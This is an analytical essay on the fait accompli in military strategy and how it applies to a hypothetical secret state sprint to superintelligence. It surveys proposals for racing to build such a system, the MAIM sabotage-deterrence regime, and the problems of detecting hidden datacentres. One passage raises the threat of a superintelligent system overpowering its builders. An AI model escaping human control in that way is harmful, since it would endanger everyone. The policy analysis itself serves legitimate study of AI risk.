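# The fait accompli in AI strategy: a secret sprint to superintelligence before rivals can react

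## The fait accompli in military strategy

A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a gain that one side takes before its opponent can respond. The opponent must then either accept the loss or escalate to undo it. Writers on artificial intelligence have applied the idea to a scenario they fear, in which one state makes an all-out effort, perhaps in secret, to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) before its rivals react. When hidden, this effort is called a secret sprint. If it succeeded, the state would hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could mount serious resistance. Under one proposed response, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals would sabotage the project before it finished.

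The military idea is much older, and attempts at it have had mixed results. Russia took Crimea from Ukraine within a few weeks in 2014. Ukraine did not fight for the peninsula, and Western governments imposed sanctions but did not send troops. Argentina tried something similar with the Falkland Islands in April 1982, but Britain sent a fleet, fought a war and retook the islands by June.

### Taking, threatening and slicing

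Neither case fits neatly into the categories that strategists inherited from the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *Arms and Influence* (1966) still sets many of the terms of the subject. Its first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguishes brute force from coercion. Brute force means taking what you want, which depends only on having enough strength but achieves nothing until the force is used. Coercion means making someone hand it over by threatening to hurt him. The victim has to understand the demand, believe the threat, and believe that giving in will spare him, and the coercer does best if the violence never happens.

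A fait accompli begins like brute force, since the taker acts without making demands or asking permission. But the seizure usually leaves the armies of the victim and its allies intact, so the taker keeps the gain only if the victim decides not to fight. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on piecemeal expansion, describes the essence of the fait accompli as the victim's forced choice between accepting the new situation and trying to reverse it.

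The outcome depends a lot on who has to move next. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* borrows the doctrine of the "last clear chance" from accident law. Under that doctrine, the blame for a collision falls on the party that could still have turned aside. In strategy, if both sides dread the collision, the advantage often goes to the side that arranges things to its liking and leaves the other to turn aside. Schelling retells a story about the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who liked to remark that Berlin was not worth a war. When someone reminded him that it was not worth a war to the Soviets either, he agreed but said that the West was the side that would have to cross a frontier.

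Schelling also distinguishes deterrence, a threat meant to keep someone from starting, from compellence, a threat meant to make someone act or undo what they have done. Compellence is harder because the threatener has to move first, set a deadline and decide how far the other side must retreat, and the other side has to back down publicly. A fait accompli forces the defender to switch from deterrence to compellence. In 1962 the United States warned the Soviet Union against putting missiles in Cuba, but the Soviets installed them anyway, and the missiles could stay there while President Kennedy looked for a response. Kennedy settled on a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet ships the last clear chance to avoid a clash. Schelling considers it good fortune that such a move was available. It also helped that the missiles could be removed. Schelling writes that "there is no second chance" when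 an act is done once and for all and nobody can withdraw it.

Alexander George and Richard Smoke, in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974), classified the ways American deterrence had failed. An opponent that believed Washington had no commitment to defend a place might seize it outright, before Washington could change its mind. George and Smoke called this the fait accompli attempt, and North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 is the standard case. An opponent unsure about the commitment would prefer a limited probe that it could call off. One that faced a firm commitment would look for pressure that the defender found awkward to answer.

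Salami tactics are a series of small faits accomplis, each too minor to provoke a major response. The name goes back to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader who boasted in the late 1940s of cutting off rivals like slices of salami. Schelling was sure that a child had invented the method. A child who is told to stay out of the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades, and soon his parents are telling him not to swim out of sight.

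The feared secret sprint is different because it would settle everything with a single gain. Faits accomplis can be decisive, and they need not involve territory. An article at War on the Rocks cites Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, which involved neither small steps nor a threat.

Defenders can discourage a land grab in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the attempt likely to fail, for instance by putting a strong garrison on the territory. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the attacker afterwards, even if the attempt succeeds. Mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, is the purest example of deterrence by punishment. Each side can still retaliate after the other strikes first, so neither gains by striking.

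A threat that large is hard to believe when only a border strip is at stake. Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, argued in slides for the research firm NSI (2018) that a deterrent can be credible against all-out attack without being credible against faits accomplis. Altman often favours a tripwire, a small force whose loss would draw its government into the war. The precedent is West Berlin, where Schelling asked what 7,000 American troops could do against the Red Army. He answered that "they can die", in a way that guaranteed the conflict would not end with their deaths.

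### The record of land grabs

Altman has also done the most to count these cases. *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) compares territory that states seized with territory they extracted by threat. *Salami Tactics* summarizes the result as about nine territorial gains by fait accompli for every one won with a threat since the First World War. This finding fit poorly with the field's models of crises, which mostly consisted of demands and concessions.

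The ratio compares only gains, so it does not show a government how likely an attempted grab is to succeed. Altman's new book, *Taking Territory*, draws on data about 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice from Dartmouth College. Before 1945, states bent on conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid war. But Altman finds that miscalculated faits accomplis sparked many of the wars since 1945, and the 2018 slides rank a miscalculated fait accompli by Russia or China as probably the most likely path to war with either country.

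Most of the recent evidence concerns small seizures, which states chose partly because they were small, so it does not provide a base rate for a bid to dominate the world.

Ahmer Tarar's *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016) traces the tactic to a commitment problem, in which a bargain might suit both sides but at least one of them cannot bind itself to keep it. Because promises are then worth little, a state may seize what it wants rather than negotiate, despite the risk.

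*Salami Tactics* models the fait accompli as a two-step game. First, a state decides whether to launch one. Then its rival, who does not know how much more the state wants, decides whether to accept the result or retaliate, either by force or by milder means such as sanctions. The rival should accept if it would lose more by retaliating than it could expect to save in present and future influence.

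Suppose a state seizes a strip of land worth 10 to its rival, and failing to retaliate would invite later seizures worth another 20. If retaliation has an even chance of reversing the first seizure and preventing the rest, it saves the rival 15 on average. The rival should retaliate if the harm it expects from doing so is less than 15, and accept the loss if the harm is greater.

The state can make the same calculation. It is most tempted to seize territory when retaliating would badly hurt the rival, when the seizure is easy and unlikely to be reversed, and when the rival does not fear further seizures but the state privately expects to make some. The rival's fear is especially important because a government that expects the first loss to end in total defeat has reason to fight over even a small strip of land.

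### Hidden weapons programmes

Secret nuclear weapons programmes are a closer analogy to a technology race than land grabs are, because rivals can see troops on seized land by the next morning.

In *Seeking the Bomb*, the political scientist Vipin Narang (2022) examined how 29 states pursued nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, France and China sprinted, building as fast as they could because nobody could stop them. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built weapons while a great power shielded them and tolerated their programs. Japan and Sweden hedged, developing the capabilities for a weapon without building one. States with a dangerous enemy and no protector had to hide their programs. They put secrecy ahead of speed and hoped to present the world with a finished weapon, which Narang calls a nuclear fait accompli. A secret sprint to superintelligence would need both the sprinter's speed and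 the hider's secrecy, which Narang treats as separate strategies.

South Africa succeeded in building nuclear weapons covertly. It confirmed this only in 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built six bombs and already dismantled them. The secrecy was incomplete, since Soviet intelligence spotted a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert in 1977 and told Washington. South Africa abandoned the planned test under foreign pressure but went on to build the bombs.

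Syria tried and failed to complete a nuclear reactor in secret. For years American and Israeli analysts had seen satellite images of a plain, undefended building on the Euphrates, with debris lying around it and no suspicious traffic, and they were not overly concerned. In March 2007 Israeli intelligence copied the laptop of the head of Syria's atomic energy agency and learned that the building housed a nearly complete reactor, a replica of North Korea's at Yongbyon. Israeli jets destroyed it on September 6. According to Narang, Syria was probably weeks away from loading the fuel, after which an attack without significant environmental damage would have been nearly impossible. The point at which Syria's gain would become much harder to reverse was therefore roughly foreseeable, and Israel risked a war to strike before it.

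Switzer (2024), in a review also titled *Seeking The Bomb*, reports from Narang's cases that of the ten states that tried to build the bomb in secret, only South Africa succeeded. That is a poor success rate, but the sample is small and can include only programmes that eventually came to light. Switzer treats Narang's theory of why states choose one strategy over another as a useful heuristic rather than a testable model. One objection is that the theory gives weight to formal defence treaties, when what should matter is whether a state believes its protector will defend it.

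Finishing the weapon does not make a state safe right away either. Narang lined up the nuclear powers other than the United States and the Soviet Union by the date each got the bomb, and found unusually high levels of military conflict from about a decade before that date to about a decade after.

### Why a coming shift in power can start a war

Israel's strike on Syria was preventive action, meaning force used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard explanation of why rational governments do this. War is wasteful, so there should always be some division of what is in dispute that both sides prefer to fighting. But a coming shift in power can prevent that bargain, because the declining state knows that even if the rising state promises to be generous later, nothing will hold it to that promise once it is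 stronger.

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 a year for ten years. A war would settle ownership for good, but each side would lose 100 by fighting it. One state is in decline. It would win a war today with a probability of 70 percent, so fighting now is worth 600 to it (70 a year for ten years, minus 100). By next year its chance of winning will have dropped to 20 percent. War would then be worth only 80 (20 a year for nine years, minus 100), and the rival, by then stronger, would have no reason to offer more than that. Even if the rival hands over the full 100 this year, waiting is worth only 180. The declining state therefore attacks, although both sides would have been better off with a bargain they could trust.

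Fearon's model takes the shift in power as given. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro treat it as the result of a state's choice to invest in arms, which changes the prediction. If a rival can see the investment and would rather fight than live with the result, its threat of preventive war can deter the state from arming, so that neither the buildup nor the war happens.

Concealment brings the danger back, because a state that might get away with arming has a reason to try, and a rival that can't see clearly has to decide what to do on suspicion alone. The rival will sometimes do nothing while a real programme finishes, and sometimes attack a state that is not arming at all, which is how Debs and Monteiro read the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. Secrecy therefore carries risks even for a state with nothing to hide, since it may be unable to prove that it isn't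 arming.

### Two conditions for success

Together, the land grabs, the bomb programmes and the models suggest that a fait accompli succeeds under two conditions. This summary of the literature combines the work of several authors.

- The gain must be complete before the rival can detect it, decide what to do and act.
- Reversing the gain must then cost the rival more than accepting it.

Argentina met the first condition in the Falklands but failed the second, because Britain was willing to fight to retake the islands. Syria narrowly failed the first. The building had been visible to satellites for years, and once Israel knew what was inside, it still had the six months or so it needed to decide and act.

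## The case for a sprint and the threat meant to stop it, 2014 to March 2025

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the winner of a race to superintelligence could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let one project take complete control of the world. Whether any project could gain that lead depends mostly on how quickly AI climbs from roughly human level to superintelligence. Bostrom noted that the leaders in past technology races usually finished a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. If the climb takes decades, the runners-up have time to copy the leader, and several powers reach superintelligence more or less together. If it takes days or weeks, the first project may finish the climb before the second has started.

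The closest historical parallel is the American atomic monopoly of the late 1940s, which did not end in conquest. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog post on Bostrom's concept, says that several hawks, including senior officers, wanted to strike the Soviet Union before it caught up, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. A state can therefore hold an enormous lead and decline to use it, though a rival would be taking a risk by counting on that restraint.

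It is also unclear what the advantage would be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, asks whether destroying the other side's nuclear and AI arsenals would be enough, and whether propaganda and persuasion could work instead. A government that knew the answer might aim for one capability, which could be much safer than building a superintelligence first and then deciding what to use it for.

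### The call for a Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned Bostrom's concept into advice for Washington. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he argued that superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage comparable only to that from nuclear weapons, and that a lead of one to three years might be enough to secure it. He compared such a lead to the advantage in the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with better technology routed Iraq's large army in weeks.

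Aschenbrenner wanted the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence first, with a comfortable lead. He thought a close race would be most dangerous because each side would abandon caution for fear of the other. He also thought China could compete unless American laboratories drastically improved their security. The secrecy he called for was limited to protecting the methods from theft, and the project's existence could still be public.

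In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a nonbinding recommendation for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in secret during the Second World War, and the comparison suggests a state effort on that scale. AGI usually means AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. That is short of superintelligence, though many people expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence.

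Some versions of the racing argument accept that rivals will fight back. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* formulates the thesis that going for a decisive advantage is America's best bet for ensuring that its values dominate the future, even if China responds by obstructing the effort or starting its own. In an extreme case, China might launch a pre-emptive strike. Anyone who holds the thesis therefore has to believe that, even after such responses, the United States would end up better off than it could have been without starting the race.

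The language of winning has since spread beyond the commission. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But they find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, which weakens the argument that America has to sprint because China already is.

### The Manhattan Trap

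Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence but argue that they lead to a different conclusion. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are reasonably rational, want above all to survive, and understand what superintelligence would mean.

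The first assumption holds only if two more things are true. The jump in military power must be very fast, since rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere with it. Superintelligence must also defeat nuclear deterrence. The United States might win an all-out war with China today, but it would not accept the loss of an American city to do so, and the same fear restrains China. A technology that removed this fear on one side would threaten the other side's existence.

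China and Russia can follow this reasoning too. If they believe it, they have grounds to attack the project before it finishes. A nuclear war would be as bad for them as losing the race, but they might think they could keep a smaller attack limited, especially with cyber or conventional weapons. Advocates of racing have not reassured them. Katzke and Futerman note that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority".

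They see three ways a state could race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals do not understand how important superintelligence is. This contradicts the second assumption.
- The project stays secret, which they consider probably impossible at the scale required.
- The rivals think they can still win. But then the race has to be close, and the leader may lose it.

A state with a comfortable lead could satisfy the third condition only by misleading its rivals about its progress, so that they kept believing the race was close. The sprint would then depend on deception even if everyone knew about the project, and a rival that discovered the truth late would have reason to panic.

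A sprint carries two dangers besides war. A system able to overpower the armies of great powers could also overpower the state that built it, if that state lost control of it. If the state kept control, the few people in charge would probably have more power at home than democratic checks and balances could contain.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. Suppose, for illustration, that a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race by both sides at 2, and holding back while the other side races at 1. If it believes the other side will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is better when *p* is above one half, so evidence that the other side is holding back can stop the race.

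Swapping the first two values, so that racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3, turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Racing then comes out ahead by 1 whatever *p* is, so no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice. The whole dispute between the racers and their critics is over which of these two outcomes ranks higher. Racing alone should rank first for someone who thinks that superintelligence will be easy to control and that rivals will not attack, but not for someone who takes the three dangers seriously.

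The paper's optimism about checking compliance is harder to accept. It assumes that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and stand apart from the rest of the economy. But the companies closest to building such a system sell AI products to the public.

### Intelligence recursion

The argument for racing depends on expecting a sudden jump in AI capabilities, usually because AI will take over AI research. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which calls this an intelligence recursion. The paper defines the term as fully autonomous research in which a population of AIs designs the next generation. Research by people using AI tools, even very good ones, does not yet count.

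The paper describes a hypothetical AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Its developer makes 10,000 copies, which work around the clock and are nominally equal to a million researchers, many times more than any laboratory employs. Because experiments still need chips and time, the paper supposes that overall progress might speed up only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

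A tenfold speedup would turn a six-month lead into a five-year lead within six months, measured at the old pace of progress. Suppose one country is six months ahead when its recursion begins, while its rival continues at the old pace. Over the next six months, the leader makes five years of progress and the rival makes half a year. The rival's half-year only offsets the leader's initial lead, so the gap is five years.

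After about three weeks the lead exceeds one year, and after a little over three months it exceeds three years. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of one to three years would be decisive, the rival has roughly three weeks to three months to notice and respond.

After six months in this example, the rival reaches the point where the leader's recursion began. If the rival can then start its own, it also moves at ten times the old pace, and the gap stops growing. If the leader has meanwhile run out of easy improvements, the rival can close the whole gap in another six months. So the sprint works only if the leader can turn its temporary lead into lasting power before the rival catches up. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that finishing a week ahead does not bring supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities.

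Five years of progress in AI research is also not the same as five years of progress in weapons. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. James Fearon, whose model of preventive war appeared above, has argued that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures protecting a nuclear arsenal. Others think spies would soon erase any lead.

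In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, the political scientist Michael Mazarr doubts that there will be a single jump to superintelligence. He expects many small steps, with AI pulling far ahead in some fields and remaining stuck in others. New scientific results would need testing, and new equipment would need factories. On this view, no single moment would offer anyone total dominance.

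These objections make instant victory less likely, but they do not eliminate the danger. A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may act on that expectation even if Fearon is right. Mazarr himself accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a Manhattan Project for AI and predict that rivals would not allow one to finish. The argument for their proposed regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), starts from the position of the trailing state. If the leader loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If the leader keeps control, it has a weapon that may be able to disarm its rivals. Both outcomes threaten the trailing state's survival, so it has a reason to disable the project early, whichever is more likely. The leader knows this, and if it expects sabotage, it has much less reason to begin.

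The deterrence chapter and the conclusion of the paper's expert version do not use the phrase "fait accompli". They refer instead to a "bid for dominance" and a "strategic monopoly", the paper's term for the position that a decisive strategic advantage would create. Hendrycks does not use the phrase in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), an interview with Kevin Frazier for the Lawfare podcast. Mazarr does not use it either, although his essay considers the case in which one side reaches superintelligence before its rival can strike.

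The authors describe a ladder of responses, each more hostile than the last:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building and how far it has got.
2. Covert sabotage, which sets the work back without an open attack.
3. Overt cyberattacks on the project or the infrastructure around it.
4. Physical attacks on datacentres.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

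A maiming attack is anything from the second rung up to a military strike on the project. Hendrycks told Frazier that physical strikes would be "pretty needless", because cheaper and less provocative methods would work. This matters because a threat to spoil a training run is easier to believe than a threat to bomb a nuclear power.

### Hiding and hardening

A state could try to escape the threat by hiding its project or by protecting it. Hendrycks does not think a modern Manhattan Project could stay secret. Satellites would detect a trillion-dollar datacentre in the desert, and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. Hendrycks did not take up the idea when Frazier joked about hollowing out a mountain, but the paper argues that burying a very large datacentre would take far longer and cost far more than building one above ground, and would make the chips harder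 to cool and replace. Insiders and hackers could still get at it, and rivals could interfere during the years of construction.

In the interview Hendrycks called the United States "basically an open book" to China on AI. He argued that American AI companies would need many years to become secure against a superpower's spies, and would lose much of their workforce in the process. He also thinks that this security would make the world less stable. This is his sharpest disagreement with Aschenbrenner, who wants to lock down the laboratories so that America can keep its lead. Hendrycks considers the leaks useful, because a rival that can see into the laboratories has less reason to assume the worst.

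### Keeping the standoff stable

The authors think states would have to work to keep the threat effective. They want states to spell out the escalation ladder, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a general war, and to say which AI projects would provoke a response. Their TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, asks the United States to announce that any rival's destabilising project will bring retaliation, and to expand its cyberattack capabilities to make the warning believable.

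They would also put datacentres far from cities. Hendrycks takes this idea from Cold War planners who proposed aiming missiles at military bases instead of populations. If a datacentre shares its power supply with a city, sabotage hurts the residents too, and their government will be under more pressure to hit back.

Transparency is meant to prevent unwarranted attacks on AI projects. The paper suggests inspections, done partly by AI so that people from a rival state learn fewer commercial and military secrets. Hendrycks's precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. But the United States withdrew in 2020 and Russia in 2021, so such an arrangement can collapse when distrust makes it most useful.

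Hendrycks and his co-authors have not made clear how much of this they think already exists. Their executive summary, which Hendrycks reproduced in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, describes the world as "already approaching" a dynamic like that of nuclear deterrence. In the Lawfare interview he was more careful, saying that he was describing where the world might be later and that China was probably not yet thinking about the idea. The second version is easier to defend, because a government cannot be deterred by a threat that nobody has made and that it has not thought of itself.

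### How MAIM differs from MAD

Hendrycks says he chose the name largely for its allusion to mutual assured destruction. He sees the two as alike because each side can badly damage something the other values, as with power grids and financial systems.

Under MAIM, however, a state has to act while its rival's project is still unfinished, rather than after an attack as under MAD. Mazarr therefore argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. MAIM instead makes readiness to strike first the basis of the system.

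MAIM is also mainly deterrence by denial, since it aims to make the project fail. Only the threats at the top of the escalation ladder, against assets unrelated to AI, resemble nuclear deterrence by punishment. Sabotage is useful only until the superintelligence exists, whereas a missile submarine can retaliate next week as well as today. Mazarr notes that a side that built superintelligence before being attacked could then block the attack.

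The regime's structure is closest to that of preventive war as Debs and Monteiro describe it. It also shares the weakness they found, because the threat deters less well when the rival's investment is hard to see.

### How it is supposed to end

The authors do not expect states to give up superintelligence forever. Hendrycks told Frazier that rivals would block a recursion unless it took place "under more agreeable conditions", with clear sharing of the benefits or some multilateral arrangement. He said this would come much later, and until then the powers would compete over robots, drones and AI chips. He compared this to the later Cold War, when the Americans and Soviets remained rivals but neither still sought a nuclear monopoly.

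Much would have to go right for that. The standoff gives the two governments time, but the time helps only if they use it to agree on who would supervise a joint recursion and who would get what from it. They would have to negotiate this while each kept the means to sabotage the other.

Most of the plan applies to a project that rivals can see. Clear escalation ladders and announced thresholds require a known activity. Remote siting and physical strikes require a known location, and inspectors can visit only sites they have been told about or have reason to suspect. Against a hidden project, the plan relies on espionage and on the argument that no project large enough to succeed could stay hidden.

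That argument is strongest for buildings, but a recursion would be software. It could run inside a known datacentre, whose use would be as hard to identify from above as that of Syria's reactor building.

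## Could a sprint finish before rivals noticed?

Radar gives governments unmistakable warning of incoming missiles in time to respond. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, published in April 2025, a month after Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan, objected that AI development offers no such warning. A government might hide a project in concealed or scattered sites. Even if it worked in the open, outsiders could struggle to tell how dangerous its AI had become. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise says that threats of sabotage keep the situation stable only while each side can see the other's projects well. It judged in 2025 that visibility was probably high, because frontier training needed many thousands of advanced chips, but warned that this could change.

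### Four ways to misjudge a rival

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments track poor proxies for progress, that progress may come in sudden jumps, that many separate laboratories do the work, and that spying on them can itself escalate a conflict. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits.

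The proxies are chips, computing power and datacentres, which governments can count. A better algorithm or a way to learn from less data may matter as much, but neither is visible in satellite images. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. DeepSeek spent considerably less on it than American companies did on their leading models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

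DeepSeek's R1 is weaker evidence for a secret sprint than it looks. OpenAI's o1 had already shown that AI gave better answers when it reasoned step by step for longer. As Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains, this gave every competitor a reason to copy the approach, and the shock was that a little-known Chinese startup did so first. Washington had failed to foresee who would catch up and how cheaply. But a secret sprint requires pulling ahead unseen, and DeepSeek did not pull ahead and released its model publicly. Still, anyone who had judged DeepSeek by its chips would have underestimated it, and a government could make the same mistake about a rival closer to the lead.

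Arnold argues that agencies would have to follow at least a dozen American laboratories that build frontier models, some at several sites. Arnold adds that the AI-assisted inspections proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* do not exist yet and might arrive too late. But a sprint would probably reduce the number of places to watch, because a state in a hurry would want to pool its chips and best researchers. Rivals would have a good chance of noticing the merger.

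An American sprint would probably be harder, and perhaps much harder, to keep secret than a Chinese one. Arnold, like Hendrycks, thinks that American laboratories are poorly guarded, while leading Chinese firms work closely with a government that places few limits on its own counterintelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, concludes that a national superintelligence project would not be easy to set up or secure. It also warns that attackers could steal or surveil closely guarded models in today's top datacentres, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Chinese firms do lose some of their advantage in secrecy by releasing many of their models openly.

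Spying could make matters worse because the access that lets a state monitor a rival's progress also lets it steal the rival's methods. The rival cannot tell which the state intends, so it tightens security and may spread false information to make its progress look slower. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap but flood the world with disinformation and noise, which would make human spies more important. Recruiting a well-placed human source can take years, so a government that starts looking for one after a sprint begins is probably too late.

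In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the risk of conflict in any race to superintelligence, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They add that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI. This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't help a government find a hidden project.

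### False alarms and missed sprints

Arnold gives an example of each mistake. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, wrongly conclude that a sprint has begun, and start a cycle of sabotage and retaliation. Or they might miss a powerful new model architecture and learn of it only when China already has superintelligence.

A state that misses a rival's sprint could lose its independence, so a frightened government may act on many false alarms rather than risk missing a real sprint. Suppose, as an invented example, that the government rates the harm of missing a sprint at 100 and the harm of attacking at 10, whether or not the sprint is real. If an attack always works, the government should attack whenever it thinks the chance of a real sprint is above 10 percent. Close to that threshold, about nine in ten attacks would hit projects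 that posed no threat.

If milder sabotage does only 2 units of damage, the threshold drops to 2 percent, so false alarms are less harmful but more frequent. In this example, only better intelligence reduces both mistakes, because it lets the government act on something firmer than a 10 percent suspicion.

Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack and tries to strike first. A government could then attack without any evidence that its rival was sprinting, because it believed the rival had misread the evidence about the government's own work.

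### How long would a recursion take?

Hendrycks had written that an intelligence recursion (fully autonomous AI research) would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, questioned this in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Abecassis wrote that others find it plausible that a recursion "could proceed too quickly" for rivals to identify it and respond.

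Hendrycks and Khoja summarise this as a claim that a recursion could take days to weeks, but Abecassis gave no figure. They reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals plenty of time. They do not examine the projections or explain why the faster ones would be wrong.

Their argument also requires a recursion to be fast. Elsewhere in the essay they warn that a country could use one to leave its rivals "in the dust", and they quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. A recursion lasting about a year would fit both halves of their argument, because rivals would have time to notice it but would still have reason to fear it. Delaney takes roughly this view in a later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. If reaching superintelligence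 takes months to years, China would probably have time to notice an American attempt and respond. If it takes much longer, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage. A sudden algorithmic leap could catch China unawares, but such a leap would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

The time a rival has also depends on how fast its own government works. Here is a response clock with invented numbers, starting on the day the recursion begins:

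- The rival detects the recursion at the end of month 4.
- Its government takes three months to decide what to do.
- Its agencies take one more month to act, so the sabotage happens at the end of month 8.

This stops a twelve-month recursion four months before it finishes. A three-week recursion would finish more than three months before anyone noticed it, so only earlier detection would help, not a faster decision.

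Even the twelve-month case may be worse for the rival than it looks. At the tenfold speedup that *Superintelligence Strategy* supposes, the leader would have gained six years by the end of month 8. Wrecking its datacentres would not erase everything it had learned. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years might be enough.

MIRI's critique also argues that, even if a recursion is slow, a government that waits for fully automated research is reacting about as late as it can. The same AI that writes ordinary software might soon design a cyberweapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. AI also takes over research gradually, so a rival may not know when the recursion has begun. Abecassis would prefer governments to watch for something earlier and easier to see, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacentres.

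Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a recursion might turn out to be too close to superintelligence, in which case inspections could help states enforce earlier limits. But states are supposed to get those inspections by threatening sabotage. Abecassis points out that this is circular, because a state must already be able to detect an activity before it can threaten sabotage over it.

### Hiding the hardware

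A large secret AI project would have to hide the heat from its chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips at about 130 megawatts. The chips turn this power into heat, which the building's cooling equipment has to remove. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how the research group Epoch AI looks for this equipment in satellite images and counts the fans to estimate a site's power consumption and then its computing capacity.

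An all-out national effort would be much easier to notice. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers one with the computing power of about 27 million H100 chips. Even with more efficient chips, it would need 7.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors.

A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 datacentres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and warns that this is probably an undercount. Investigators could look for unusual power use, but utilities in a hostile country would not cooperate, and a government can generate its own electricity. Some naval reactors produce enough power for such a site. Power monitoring therefore works best alongside satellite imagery, since a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of electricity.

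Hiding a site of a given capacity is also getting easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site that needs 130 megawatts today could be matched by one that needs about 50 megawatts in two years, or 32 in three. But the computing capacity used at the frontier is growing too, so a site whose capacity stays the same falls further behind.

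*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state trying to hide its AI training could use 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea only in demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need so much hands-on maintenance. Satellites would probably reveal the construction, but a finished site would be much harder to find. Underground sites would be easier to maintain and to build unnoticed, though perhaps easier to detect once running.

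So a state might be able to hide a site of that size, with difficulty, but the site might not be enough to win. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. One branch includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, at a time when the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The covert project has only about one two-hundredth of the computing power that everyone else devotes to research, so it progresses slowly. *AI 2040* says that rivals would very probably detect it anyway, but *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

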